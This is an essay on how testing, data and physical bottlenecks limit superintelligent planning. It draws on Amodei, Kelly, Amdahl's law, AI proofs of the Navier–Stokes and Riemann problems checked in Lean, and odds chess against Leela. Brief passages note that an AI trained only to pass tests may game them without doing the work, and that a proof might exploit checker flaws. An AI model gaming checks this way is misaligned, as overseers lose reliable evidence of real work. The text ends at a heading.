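# How feedback and physical bottlenecks limit superintelligent planning

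## The argument that thinking cannot replace testing and building

Superintelligence usually means an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, though still subject to physical law. People who expect such a system disagree about how quickly it could change the world. Some think it would solve most scientific and engineering problems within days or weeks, because it could do centuries of thinking in that time. Others answer that thinking is only part of the work. A new drug has to be tested in patients and a new chip has to be made in a factory, and a smarter designer does not speed up the trial or the factory.

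The argument borrows some terms from control engineering. Baking bread in an unfamiliar oven illustrates them. A baker who follows the recipe exactly, taking the loaf out after forty minutes at 230 degrees, is using an open-loop plan, which is fixed in advance and carried out without correction. If the baker instead looks through the glass after twenty minutes, sees the crust darkening on the left, turns the tin and lowers the heat, the plan is closed-loop. It uses feedback, which is information about the result of an action that the planner can use to choose its next action. Loop time is the time between acting and responding to the result. It is a few minutes for a baker watching the oven, but most of a day for one improving the recipe, because every new version needs a new loaf. For AI systems that build their successors, it is the time from one generation to the next.

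Open-loop plans, which are carried out without feedback, sometimes work as well as plans that use it. A baker who knows the oven well can set the timer and leave the house. Much of the dispute about superintelligence is over the extent to which knowledge can replace observation.

The baker can get stuck in two ways. The first is a lack of information. If nobody has told the baker that the oven runs hot on the left, the baker can check the oven or work it out from other evidence, such as scorch marks on the old tins. The second is a lack of time or materials. Even if the baker knows everything about the oven, the dough still needs two hours to rise, and one oven may be too few for forty guests. Understanding yeast may suggest a warmer shelf, but the baker still has to wait for the dough. The rising dough is an external bottleneck, which is something outside the planner's thinking, such as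 a test, a machine, a material or a permission, that sets the pace of the whole process.

### Thinkism

In 2008 the technology writer Kevin Kelly posted *Thinkism* on his blog, The Technium. *Thinkism* criticizes the idea of the Singularity, in which a smarter-than-human AI would build a still smarter one, and so on, until AIs had solved every technical problem. Kelly quotes a scenario in which such an AI takes over the internet's spare computing power in a few hours, works out how to design proteins in a few more, and emails rush orders to commercial laboratories. Two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a machine for building nanotechnology. Kelly himself predicts that "not much" will happen the day after such an AI appears.

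Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that intelligence alone solves problems, which he says confuses intelligence with work. He argues that nobody, however clever, could work out how cells age by reading everything ever published on the human body, because the papers do not contain enough of the right data. Likewise, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without data from a collider. Kelly also argues that experiments on living things take days, months or years, whoever designs them, because a cell's metabolism runs at its own speed. He thinks simulation does not avoid this delay, because somebody still has to check the simulation against a real cell, at the cell's pace.

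Kelly thinks machines smarter than people are probably possible, may well arrive before 2045, and would speed up science. But he denies that the results would be instant.

His argument is weak because he asserts, but does not show, which answers are missing from existing data. Protein folding turned out to be a difficult case for it. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, has since predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) estimate that this was in some ways worth millions of researcher-years of laboratory work, though they add that the predictions leave many of the proteins' biological properties unexplained. AlphaFold still depended on testing, because it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, but it got far more out of those existing measurements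 than anyone had before.

### Returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and used to work in biology, made a more careful version of the argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He starts with an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once it runs out of planes, another pilot adds very little, and economists would say that the marginal return to pilots is low. Amodei wants people to ask about the marginal return to intelligence, meaning how much more gets done when the planner becomes more intelligent and everything else stays the same.

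He names five factors that could limit progress, as the missing planes do. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells, animals and hardware operate at their own speeds, and experiments often have to run in sequence because each needs the result of the one before. The second is the need for data. His example, like Kelly's, is particle physics, which has many ingenious theories and too few measurements to choose among them. The third is intrinsic complexity, as in chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, each halving of the initial error extends the useful forecast by only one day. The fourth is constraints from humans, including the legal requirements on clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits. The fifth is physical law. For example, nothing can travel faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum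 amount of energy.

These limits differ in how firmly they would hold. Physical law permanently constrains every planner, but human rules depend on the planner respecting them. Amodei explicitly assumes an aligned AI, which would not want to break laws or harm people to go faster. If an AI was willing to do either, the rules would constrain it only as far as people could enforce them.

Amodei also thinks the remaining factors can change. A hard limit this year may give way later, once AI has produced a cell-culture method that replaces an animal experiment, a bigger particle accelerator, or a better system of clinical trials. He expects AI to run into bottlenecks everywhere at first and then increasingly find ways around them, even if some never disappear. So he rejects both the overnight Singularity and the view that smarter-than-human AI would add very little. His forecast falls between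 the two: 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years.

DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the newest statement of the bottleneck argument in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*. He supposes that AI does nearly every computer-based scientific task better, faster and more cheaply than people, and then considers what would still be scarce. His example is a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose ten thousand compositions, and simulations cut these to forty. The programme picks six to synthesise, but the instrument schedule has room for only two.

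DeBardeleben raises the obvious objection that choosing candidates and checking claims are also reasoning, so capable agents ought to make those easy too. He accepts this and argues that a limit remains wherever a task depends on something that inference cannot supply, such as a measurement nobody has made. This seems right, but it leaves open how many measurements a much better reasoner would need. If the simulations had narrowed ten thousand compositions to two, for example, the instrument schedule would not have been an obstacle.

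### Amdahl's law

How much a bottleneck matters depends on how much of the work it covers. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the point about computers in 1967, and it applies to any project. Suppose that a share p of the work becomes s times faster while the rest, 1 − p, stays as slow as it was. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − p) + p/s. The overall speed-up S is the old time divided by the new:

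S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

In a ten-month project with two months of thinking and eight months of building and testing, p is 0.2. If thinking becomes ten times faster, the whole project becomes about 1.22 times faster. If thinking becomes infinitely fast, p/s falls to zero and S is 1/0.8, or 1.25, because the eight months of building and testing remain.

In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, a paper on people who work with AI agents, Liang (2026) points out that if a share p of the work can be accelerated, the overall speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − p). A tenfold speed-up therefore requires that the part that does not accelerate be no more than a tenth of the original work. Liang uses this reasoning to explain why Amodei's forecast runs to years and not months. But the slow part in Liang's model is human judgement, the time people spend saying what they want and checking what they got. This limit comes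 from the planner, so it would disappear if an AI took over the judging and did it better. Liang treats physical delays, such as clinical trials, as a separate and additional constraint.

Nobody in this dispute rejects the arithmetic. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, use a version of it in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their example, a shopping trip takes three hours, including two hours riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, but no car can cut it to less than an hour, because the shopping itself takes that long.

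Better thinking might also shorten the physical part of a project, as a list can cut an hour's shopping to twenty minutes. Amdahl's law in its plain form leaves this out, because it assumes that the slow part stays the same size when thinking improves. If the physical part becomes r times faster as well, the formula becomes S = 1/((1 − p)/r + p/s). For biomedical research, *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) gives upper bounds of about 100 times for thinking tasks and about 25 times for physical ones. With those values, the ten-month project becomes about 29 times faster, compared with 1.25 times if the physical part stays the same. Nearly all of the difference comes from the faster physical work, so the debate should focus on how much that work can speed up. The 29 is not a forecast, because both upper bounds extrapolate from unusually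 favourable cases.

### Four ways around a bottleneck

A better planner can shorten physical testing by needing fewer tests, choosing more informative ones, running many at once, and building better instruments.

In an old type of puzzle, one of 1,000 blood samples is infected, and the laboratory's test takes a day. Someone who tests one sample a day will need about 500 days on average. A cleverer person mixes drops from half the samples in one tube and tests the mixture. Either result clears half the samples, and repeating this with the remaining samples finds the infected one in ten days, since ten halvings reduce 1,000 to one. An even faster method is to number the samples from 1 to 1,000 in ten-digit binary and prepare ten tubes, one for each digit position. Each tube gets a drop from every sample whose number has a one in that position. The laboratory tests all ten tubes at the same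 time, and the next day the results give the infected sample's number, with a positive tube for each one and a negative tube for each zero.

That cuts the time from 500 days to one, with the same equipment. Thinking about the thousand samples, for however long, would not reveal which one is infected, so the planner must still wait a day for the test. But it might use hospital records to narrow the thousand samples to thirty suspects, which need only five tubes, or invent a test that takes only an hour.

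The puzzle's solution works because the possible answers are known in advance and the test never errs. Research seldom meets both conditions. Very often a scientist cannot design the next experiment until the results of the last one are in, so the experiments cannot all be prepared at the start, as the ten tubes can.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that serial experiments, drug trials, laboratory equipment and pilot plants would all slow progress. But they argue that when experiments are scarce and thinking is abundant, it is worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of research labour on designing the most useful experiments and learning as much as possible from the data. AI researchers could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, run others in parallel, and later have robots do the laboratory work. Overall progress is also an average across fields, so it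 could be fast even if medicine stalled while mathematics and computer science advanced quickly.

Amodei uses CRISPR as an example of how much can go unnoticed in old data. Biologists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but people took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Missing instruments do not explain most of that delay.

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of technological progress in a decade is likely once AI matches human researchers. Their calculation assumes that more thinking can always make up, at a declining rate, for a lack of physical work, and vice versa. In their formula, a thousandfold increase in thinking produces about 126 times as much research effort even if every laboratory stays at its present size (1,000 to the power 0.7, because they put labour's share of research spending at 70%). Under Amdahl's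 law, by contrast, a fixed slow part limits the total speedup no matter how much thinking is added. In a footnote they try a harsher model, where AI researchers use up the work that can run in parallel and then mostly wait for serial experiments, and they admit that the case then "no longer seems clear".

### How much a little evidence can settle

Testing each tube in the blood puzzle answered a yes-or-no question with about even odds, which gives one bit of evidence. Ten bits can single out one possibility among 1,024, twenty bits one in about a million, and thirty bits one in about a billion. Each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, so a few hundred bits could in principle single out one theory from more than anyone could ever write down. A photograph contains millions of bits.

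In Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, the stars begin to flicker, one per second, over an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and people as smart as Einstein are common. The flickers form a message of 4,194,304 bits, which takes about a month and a half to arrive. Further messages follow every ten years. The messages turn out to be frames of a picture from another universe, and the people of Earth, with a decade to think about each frame, work out much of that universe's physics. They eventually trick one of the senders into mixing some vials, and build their own machines in the other universe. The senders live far more slowly, so for them three days have passed since they began to speak.

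Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of the evidence he had. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that the information in evidence is limited. One more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, a repetitive message holds no more information than its compressed version, and a bit unrelated to a fact reveals nothing about it. But he complains that when people hear "limited", they imagine a limit near the human level.

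A computational physicist who writes under the pen name titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*. Titotal agrees that a superintelligence would learn a great deal from the early frames, including that there are objects, that space has three dimensions, and that things accelerate. After that the returns drop quickly, because frame 2,001 is much like the 2,000 before it. If anything, the webcam footage is evidence against Newton's law, because two apples fall side by side and do not drift together. The pull between them is a few trillionths of a newton, and a light breeze pushes billions of times harder. To guess that masses attract, the AI would have to suppose an enormous mass somewhere out of view, when simpler explanations fit equally well, such as the camera being on an accelerating spaceship. To measure the pull between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish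 had to build an apparatus with a 160-kilogram ball and a cage to keep out the wind.

Some of this criticism misses Yudkowsky's claim, which was only that relativity would be on the list of hypotheses, not necessarily at the top. But a planner that wants to act needs to know which hypothesis is true, and here the story itself supports titotal's point. After the first message, two theories survive: one treats the message as a projection from a five-dimensional space, and the other treats it as a grid of cells that update by fixed rules. A planet of geniuses cannot decide between them in ten years of work, but the first 128 bits of the second message settle the question. The geniuses' earlier thinking made those bits far more valuable, though they still had to wait for them to arrive.

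Reasoning is also less able to supply particular facts than general laws. The basic laws of physics are short, and perhaps a strong enough reasoner could infer them from very little data. But physics permits a vast number of possible cells, and the ones on Earth are the outcome of billions of years of accidents. The human genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, so writing it down takes up to six billion bits, which people could learn only by sequencing DNA, not by deriving them from the laws of physics. Such facts are contingent, meaning they could have been otherwise, so a planner needs observations to know them, whether its own or someone else's.

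This is a good reply to the webcam example, but it doesn't fully support Kelly's argument. A superintelligence would start with the enormous number of contingent facts that people have already recorded, and we can't tell from human practice how many more observations it would need. Nobody knows whether it could skip fifty of the next thousand experiments on ageing or nine hundred and fifty.

### Whether Amodei's picture is of superintelligence

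Amodei's essay is the most detailed account of the limits on intelligence, but some critics doubt that it is about superintelligence. He describes "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He repeated the definition in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

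In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objects that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay a little smarter than the smartest humans, and much faster, for five to ten years, without saying why it should stop there. Another points to a footnote in which Amodei says he expects powerful AI to help create still more powerful AI, but thinks the effect will be smaller than people imagine, because the returns to intelligence decrease and other factors take over. On that view, AI could go far beyond genius, but the benefit would be small. The commenter who quotes the footnote disagrees, and doubts that anyone could be confident that most of the bottlenecks Amodei lists can't be sped up, when the effort put into finding ways to do so would be many times what civilisation has ever devoted to any subject. A further comment suggests that robots alone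 could make experiments ten times faster than they are in human hands.

Part of the gap may be about what Amodei wants. He writes that the pace he describes is probably close to the most that society can absorb without extreme turbulence, so his forecast is partly about how fast a well-behaved AI would choose to go. The rest is a disagreement about returns to intelligence above the human range. A million fast geniuses would certainly find the trick with the ten tubes, but it is much harder to say whether there are tricks that no number of geniuses would find, because the evidence comes from people. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that in some fields exceptional researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their peers, although people differ only modestly in brain size and schooling. That suggests that more intelligence still helps at the top of the human range, but it doesn't show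 at what point it would stop helping.

When a human planner or a present-day AI system runs into a limit, the transfer question is whether that limit would also bind a far more intelligent planner. It has to be settled before drawing any conclusion about superintelligence. A rough way to answer it is to imagine a much better mind working with the same observations, machines and hours. If that mind would have succeeded, the limit came from the original planner's abilities. If it would still have had to wait for the same test or guess at the same missing fact, the limit came from the world, at least until the planner found a way to change the test.

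## Mathematics and software, where checking is fast and cheap

The outside world slows a planner least in mathematics, because a proof needs no laboratory, factory or permit. If thinking alone can get far in any field, it should be this one, and in 2026 it got very far. In September, AI agents at OpenAI settled a ninety-year-old question about fluid flow in under four days. In November, a mathematician working with Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Software has much the same advantage, because a computer can run a new program immediately and check whether it does what it should.

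### How Lean checks a proof

For most of history, the only way to check a proof was to have another mathematician read it, which could take months and still miss a mistake. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. To prove on paper that the sum of two even numbers is even, it is enough to write 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). In Lean, the writer must also define "even", specify where m and n come from, and name the distributive law as the rule that allows the rewriting. The checker looks up that law, substitutes 2, m and n, and rejects the proof if the result differs from the line in the proof.

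Lean treats every statement as a type, roughly a kind of object, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that takes any proof of P and returns a proof of Q. To check a proof, a fairly small program called the kernel only has to make sure that every function receives the kind of input it accepts. The result does not depend on who or what wrote the proof.

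Translating a proof into Lean used to be the slow part of checking it. Formalising the 129-page proof of Fermat's last theorem looked like years of work, but Claude did it in 11 days with limited human guidance, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*. Translation is thinking work, so it became fast once AI could do it. Part of the time spent on checking was therefore due to the planner's limited ability.

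### Training on automatic checks

Developers also use automatic checks to train AI. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a training program strengthens whatever led to success. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times, and a checker scores each attempt 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. A common method is to subtract the group's average from each score. If two attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The program then adjusts the model's internal settings to make the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Nobody has to read the attempts, so the model can practise on an enormous number of problems.

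If all eight attempts fail, though, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. A pass-or-fail check also gives little evidence when success is rare. If one attempt in a million succeeds, each check gives about 0.00002 bits on average. Fast checks therefore help most with problems that the model can already solve some of the time. No model could learn to prove the Riemann hypothesis by guessing whole proofs and checking each one in Lean.

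### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Aircraft designers and weather forecasters rely on them, but nobody knew whether the equations allow a flow that starts smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that they do, if a suitable smooth force acts on the fluid. In OpenAI's solution, a vortex spirals inward and stretches out, speeding up without limit as it shrinks, while its energy stays finite.

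The project was a closed-loop plan with a loop time of hours or days. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium problem, with some groups trying to prove a claim and others trying to disprove it. They also added some easier problems. Nearly a hundred agents solved one of these in about fifty hours, a question similar to Navier–Stokes but for a fluid with no viscosity and no outside force. The researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the new solution. Later they shared the most useful ideas from each group with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents had started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write and check it in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of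 Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that the Lean check had given mathematicians confidence in the result.

The main external bottleneck was computing power. If 10,000 agents had all run for the full 88 hours, they would have done about a century of continuous work. The agents wrote roughly 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison (2026) calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes part would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI used a stronger,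 unreleased model, so its real costs may have been quite different.

OpenAI's researchers launched the effort after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour was about Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had spent most of a year working on related problems with the help of AI. They had solved a different problem, the forced version of the problem without viscosity. Buckmaster questions how independent OpenAI's work was, while OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. Willison wonders whether merely knowing that an unpublished solution exists could now prompt a search costing millions. Even a false rumour can help a planner choose where to direct its effort, which Lean cannot do.

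### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, the function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + ..., and mathematicians extend it to all complex numbers except s = 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, which would tightly limit how irregularly the primes can be spread.

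Claude had already tried to prove the hypothesis and failed. Anthropic reported that in that attempt, a research version of Claude raised the proven minimum share of these zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. The successful attempt was Alpöge's. According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), his timeline of the advances that led to it starts with an OpenAI result on 6 October and ends on 16 November.

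Alpöge contributed the approach. He wanted to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a much simplified version of the problem, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real one. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The proof builds on an argument by the mathematician Stepanov, which settles a version of the hypothesis in a neighbouring field. That argument uses multiplicity, meaning that a function vanishes several times at the same point, which mathematicians can detect by differentiating. Whole numbers have no ordinary derivative, so Alpöge and Claude considered imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, an operation from another part of number theory. Claude suggested a chain of √X links for a sum of length X. Alpöge expects this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

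It is hard to say how far Claude would have got without Alpöge. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Quanta's reporter contrasted his months of expert guidance with a batch of several hundred results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. Not every new result needed an expert's sense of direction, but the Riemann hypothesis was not among the results in that batch.

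Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary paper, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day, on the basis of four checks:

- Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
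- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the statement in Mathlib.
- Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The community also guarded against a proof that exploited a flaw in the checking. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. The checks ran on an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the original could not have interfered.

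*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the fastest checker took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads to check about 1.5 million declarations, such as definitions and theorems. A second, independently written checker took about 28 minutes. Nearly all of the work was thinking, so by Amdahl's law the part that stayed slow put almost no limit on the overall speed-up.

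Well-informed people had expected the problem to last much longer. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Professional forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. They had misjudged how soon more thinking could solve the problem, which is a good reason to distrust confident estimates of what it could do in other fields. Physical processes such as growing a cell culture would still take just as long.

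Even in mathematics, a superintelligence would face some limits that more intelligence could not remove, though these limits did not stop anyone doing mathematics in 2026. Computers are finite, and some theorems may have no proof short enough for any computer to write down. Kurt Gödel also showed in 1931 that for any consistent set of axioms that a computer can list and that is rich enough for arithmetic, some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms.

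### Porting Bun and rebuilding games

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated about 535,000 lines of it from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. A translation like this is easier to check than a new program because the old version already shows the correct behaviour. Anyone can give both versions the same input and compare the outputs.

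Hobbyists use AI in a similar way to recover the source code of commercial video games, a task that used to take volunteer teams years. A commercial game ships only as machine instructions, which a program called a compiler produced from source code that the publisher kept. To recover a piece of the source, an AI agent can write a candidate, run it through the same compiler and compare the result with the original, byte by byte. A mismatch shows which instructions differ, so a failed attempt gives the agent far more information than a simple pass-or-fail result would. According to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026), this automatic comparison is why the work suits AI agents.

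The comparison doesn't measure readability, which programmers care about. Compilers usually discard comments and most of the names programmers chose, so source code can match the original perfectly and still be hard to read.

### When passing the tests is not enough

Most programming work has no original to match, so programmers use tests instead. The widely used benchmark SWE-bench takes real bug reports from open-source projects. The AI gets the project's code and the report and writes a fix. The grader then runs tests that failed before people fixed the bug and passed afterwards, along with others that should keep passing. This is quick and cheap, but a fix can pass and still leave the project's maintainers with clumsy code, code copied from elsewhere in the project, or a broken feature that no test covers.

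*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) reports that maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed mentions the figure in passing, without saying how many solutions the maintainers reviewed or how often they would reject fixes written by people. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the AI. The essay also dates from May 2026, before the strongest current models. Still, a gap that large would mean that the score is a proxy, and that training on it could increase passes more than it increases usable fixes.

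A superintelligence might not close this gap. It would certainly understand better what the maintainers want, but it would also be better at finding ways to pass a test without doing the work. If its training had rewarded only passing, it might use these shortcuts, so a test that is good enough for a weak planner can be useless for a strong one.

### Cheap checks or greater ability

AI may have done so well in mathematics and code because answers there are quick and easy to check, so models can practise extensively and discard their mistakes. Or the models may have become better thinkers, and the improvement appeared first in mathematics. If easy checking explains the success, a superintelligence would be much less impressive in fields where answers take years to arrive, whereas better thinking should carry over to those fields.

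Reed thinks AI gets good at what it has a chance to practise. He cites a company where an engineer spends a week building each training environment to fix a single observed failure, and he argues that AI needs practice in the real economy. Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a more alarming conclusion from a similar idea. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he says the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar inference from mathematics to AI research. Williams thinks such ability may hardly extend beyond abstract fields, and that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

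Easy checking can't be the whole explanation, because Lean was already available when Claude's earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis failed. OpenAI's agents also found their proof before a different model put it into Lean. The agents could run code and may have tested pieces as they went, but for 88 hours they mostly had to judge for themselves which ideas were sound. But they may have acquired that judgement by training on problems with automatic checks, so the episode doesn't show that it would work on a problem such as drug design.

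An experiment could test whether general ability or practice better explains the results. Developers would train one copy of a model on mathematics and code with automatic checks, and put the same effort into other training for a second copy. Both copies would then work on problems from other fields whose answers the experimenters know but have never published, such as the results of finished laboratory studies. If the first copy did much better on these problems, the ability would be general. If it did better only at mathematics and code, practice would be the better explanation. A cheaper test is to give an older model the same checker and a thousand times as many attempts, and see whether it catches up with newer models. For now, easy checking seems to explain why models succeeded first in mathematics and code, and greater ability seems to explain why the famous problems were solved in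 2026 rather than earlier.

### What a proof checker cannot judge

Lean checks that a formal proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to judge whether the statement means what they think it means. This is why experts had to vet the definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which was manageable because the definition is only a couple of lines long.

A successful Lean check does not show that the written version of a proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when it is really (x + 1)(x − 1)². Asked to put the argument into Lean, ChatGPT produced a correct proof without mentioning the error, so the check passed. They also found mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In one place,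 OpenAI's paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the Lean version needs five. They do not claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. But anyone who wants to build on a step in the paper still has to check that step.

Understanding also takes longer than checking. Five days after the Riemann proof appeared, Anthropic staff and Claude had cut it from 17 million lines to about 76,000 (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). By then, Rubinstein's own guide for human readers, written with the help of three AIs, had reached 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. In late November, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026) shortened the Navier–Stokes argument by removing several stages of the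 construction.

Lean also can't be used to judge whether a theorem is worth proving. The Clay Institute had chosen the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI's researchers decided when to drop the other problems for it. Engineering uses for the result may be years away, if they ever come, according to Kovac's *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?* The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that understanding is fundamentally about knowing what to ask. AI may be learning some of that too. Claude's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis answered a related question that it came across while failing at the one it had been given. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who later ran some of the checks on the full proof, said in Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) that this was interesting research, as opposed to solving problems that people feed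 in. Sutherland could judge this because he knew what number theorists had been trying to find out, whereas Lean checks only whether a proof is valid, even if the proof merely shows that 67.2 is greater than 41.6.

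## Chess with missing pieces

In mathematics, a planner needs little except good ideas and computing time, but a chess player also needs pieces. Even though both players see the whole board and know the rules, the better player can lose by starting with too few pieces. In odds games, the stronger side deliberately starts without a knight, a rook or even the queen. Paul Morphy, the best player of the mid-nineteenth century, often gave odds. Today, giving odds is one of the few ways to make a game between a person and a chess engine close.

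Chess players measure strength in Elo points. Someone rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%, counting a draw as half a point. International masters usually have ratings of about 2,400 and grandmasters 2,500 or more. The highest human rating ever is 2,882, and the top engines are rated above 3,500. Results also depend on how much time the players have. In a "3+2" game, each player has three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for every move. Games this fast are called blitz, and games of an hour or more per player are called classical.

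### From Komodo to Leela

For years, engines could not make up for a missing knight against a grandmaster, and even playing without two pawns could be too much. In 2015 Komodo, then the top-rated engine, played without two pawns against the grandmaster Petr Neuman. Gersenson's *Komodo 9 odds matches against GMs* (2015) reports that after two draws, Neuman won three endgames in a row by setting up a solid pawn structure and forcing exchanges. A later version of Komodo played without a knight against David Smerdon, with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds a move, and lost 5-1. Doggers's *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds* reports that about three quarters of the predictions, including many by grandmasters, had favoured the computer.

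Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a free engine that learned chess mainly by playing against itself. In March 2024 it played the grandmaster David Navara, starting each game without one of its knights, and lost the match with two wins, two draws and six losses. Its developers then trained a version for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes an unofficial match in which this version gave a knight to the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. The time control was the same as in Smerdon's match, but Leela won 14 of the 18 games and lost two. Much of what had looked like a limit on any engine missing a knight was due to how the earlier engines played.

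Leela later played Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, at bigger handicaps. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) reports that Nakamura lost one blitz match 14–2 with an extra knight and another 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook. He drew a match of even faster games with an extra queen. In March 2026 the Leela team offered $300 to the first titled player to make a winning score over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela played without its queen and the human without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong won 20–14.

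People do much better when they have more time. The table gives some of Leela's results, mostly from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) and *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

| Leela plays without | Opponents | Time control | Leela's wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a knight | Awonder Liang, December 2024 | 3+2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| a knight | Awonder Liang, December 2024 | longer | 0 | 3 | 1 |
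| a knight | Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 60+30 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| a rook | grandmasters in the world top 50, 2025 | mostly 3+2 | 39 | 11 | 9 |
| a rook | players averaging 2,166, November 2025 | 90+30 | 18 | 8 | 5 |

Leela played at about blitz speed or faster in all of these games, so the extra time went to its opponents. The Leela team estimates that, at rook odds, moving from 3+2 to 90+30 is worth about 600 Elo points to a strong human. The team thinks an even match in classical games would need a player rated about 2,400 at rook odds and 2,600 at knight odds. The evidence for slow games is limited. Benjamin's match took place before a major upgrade to Leela, and many of the players in the last row were teenagers who were probably stronger than their ratings.

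### How Leela plays from behind

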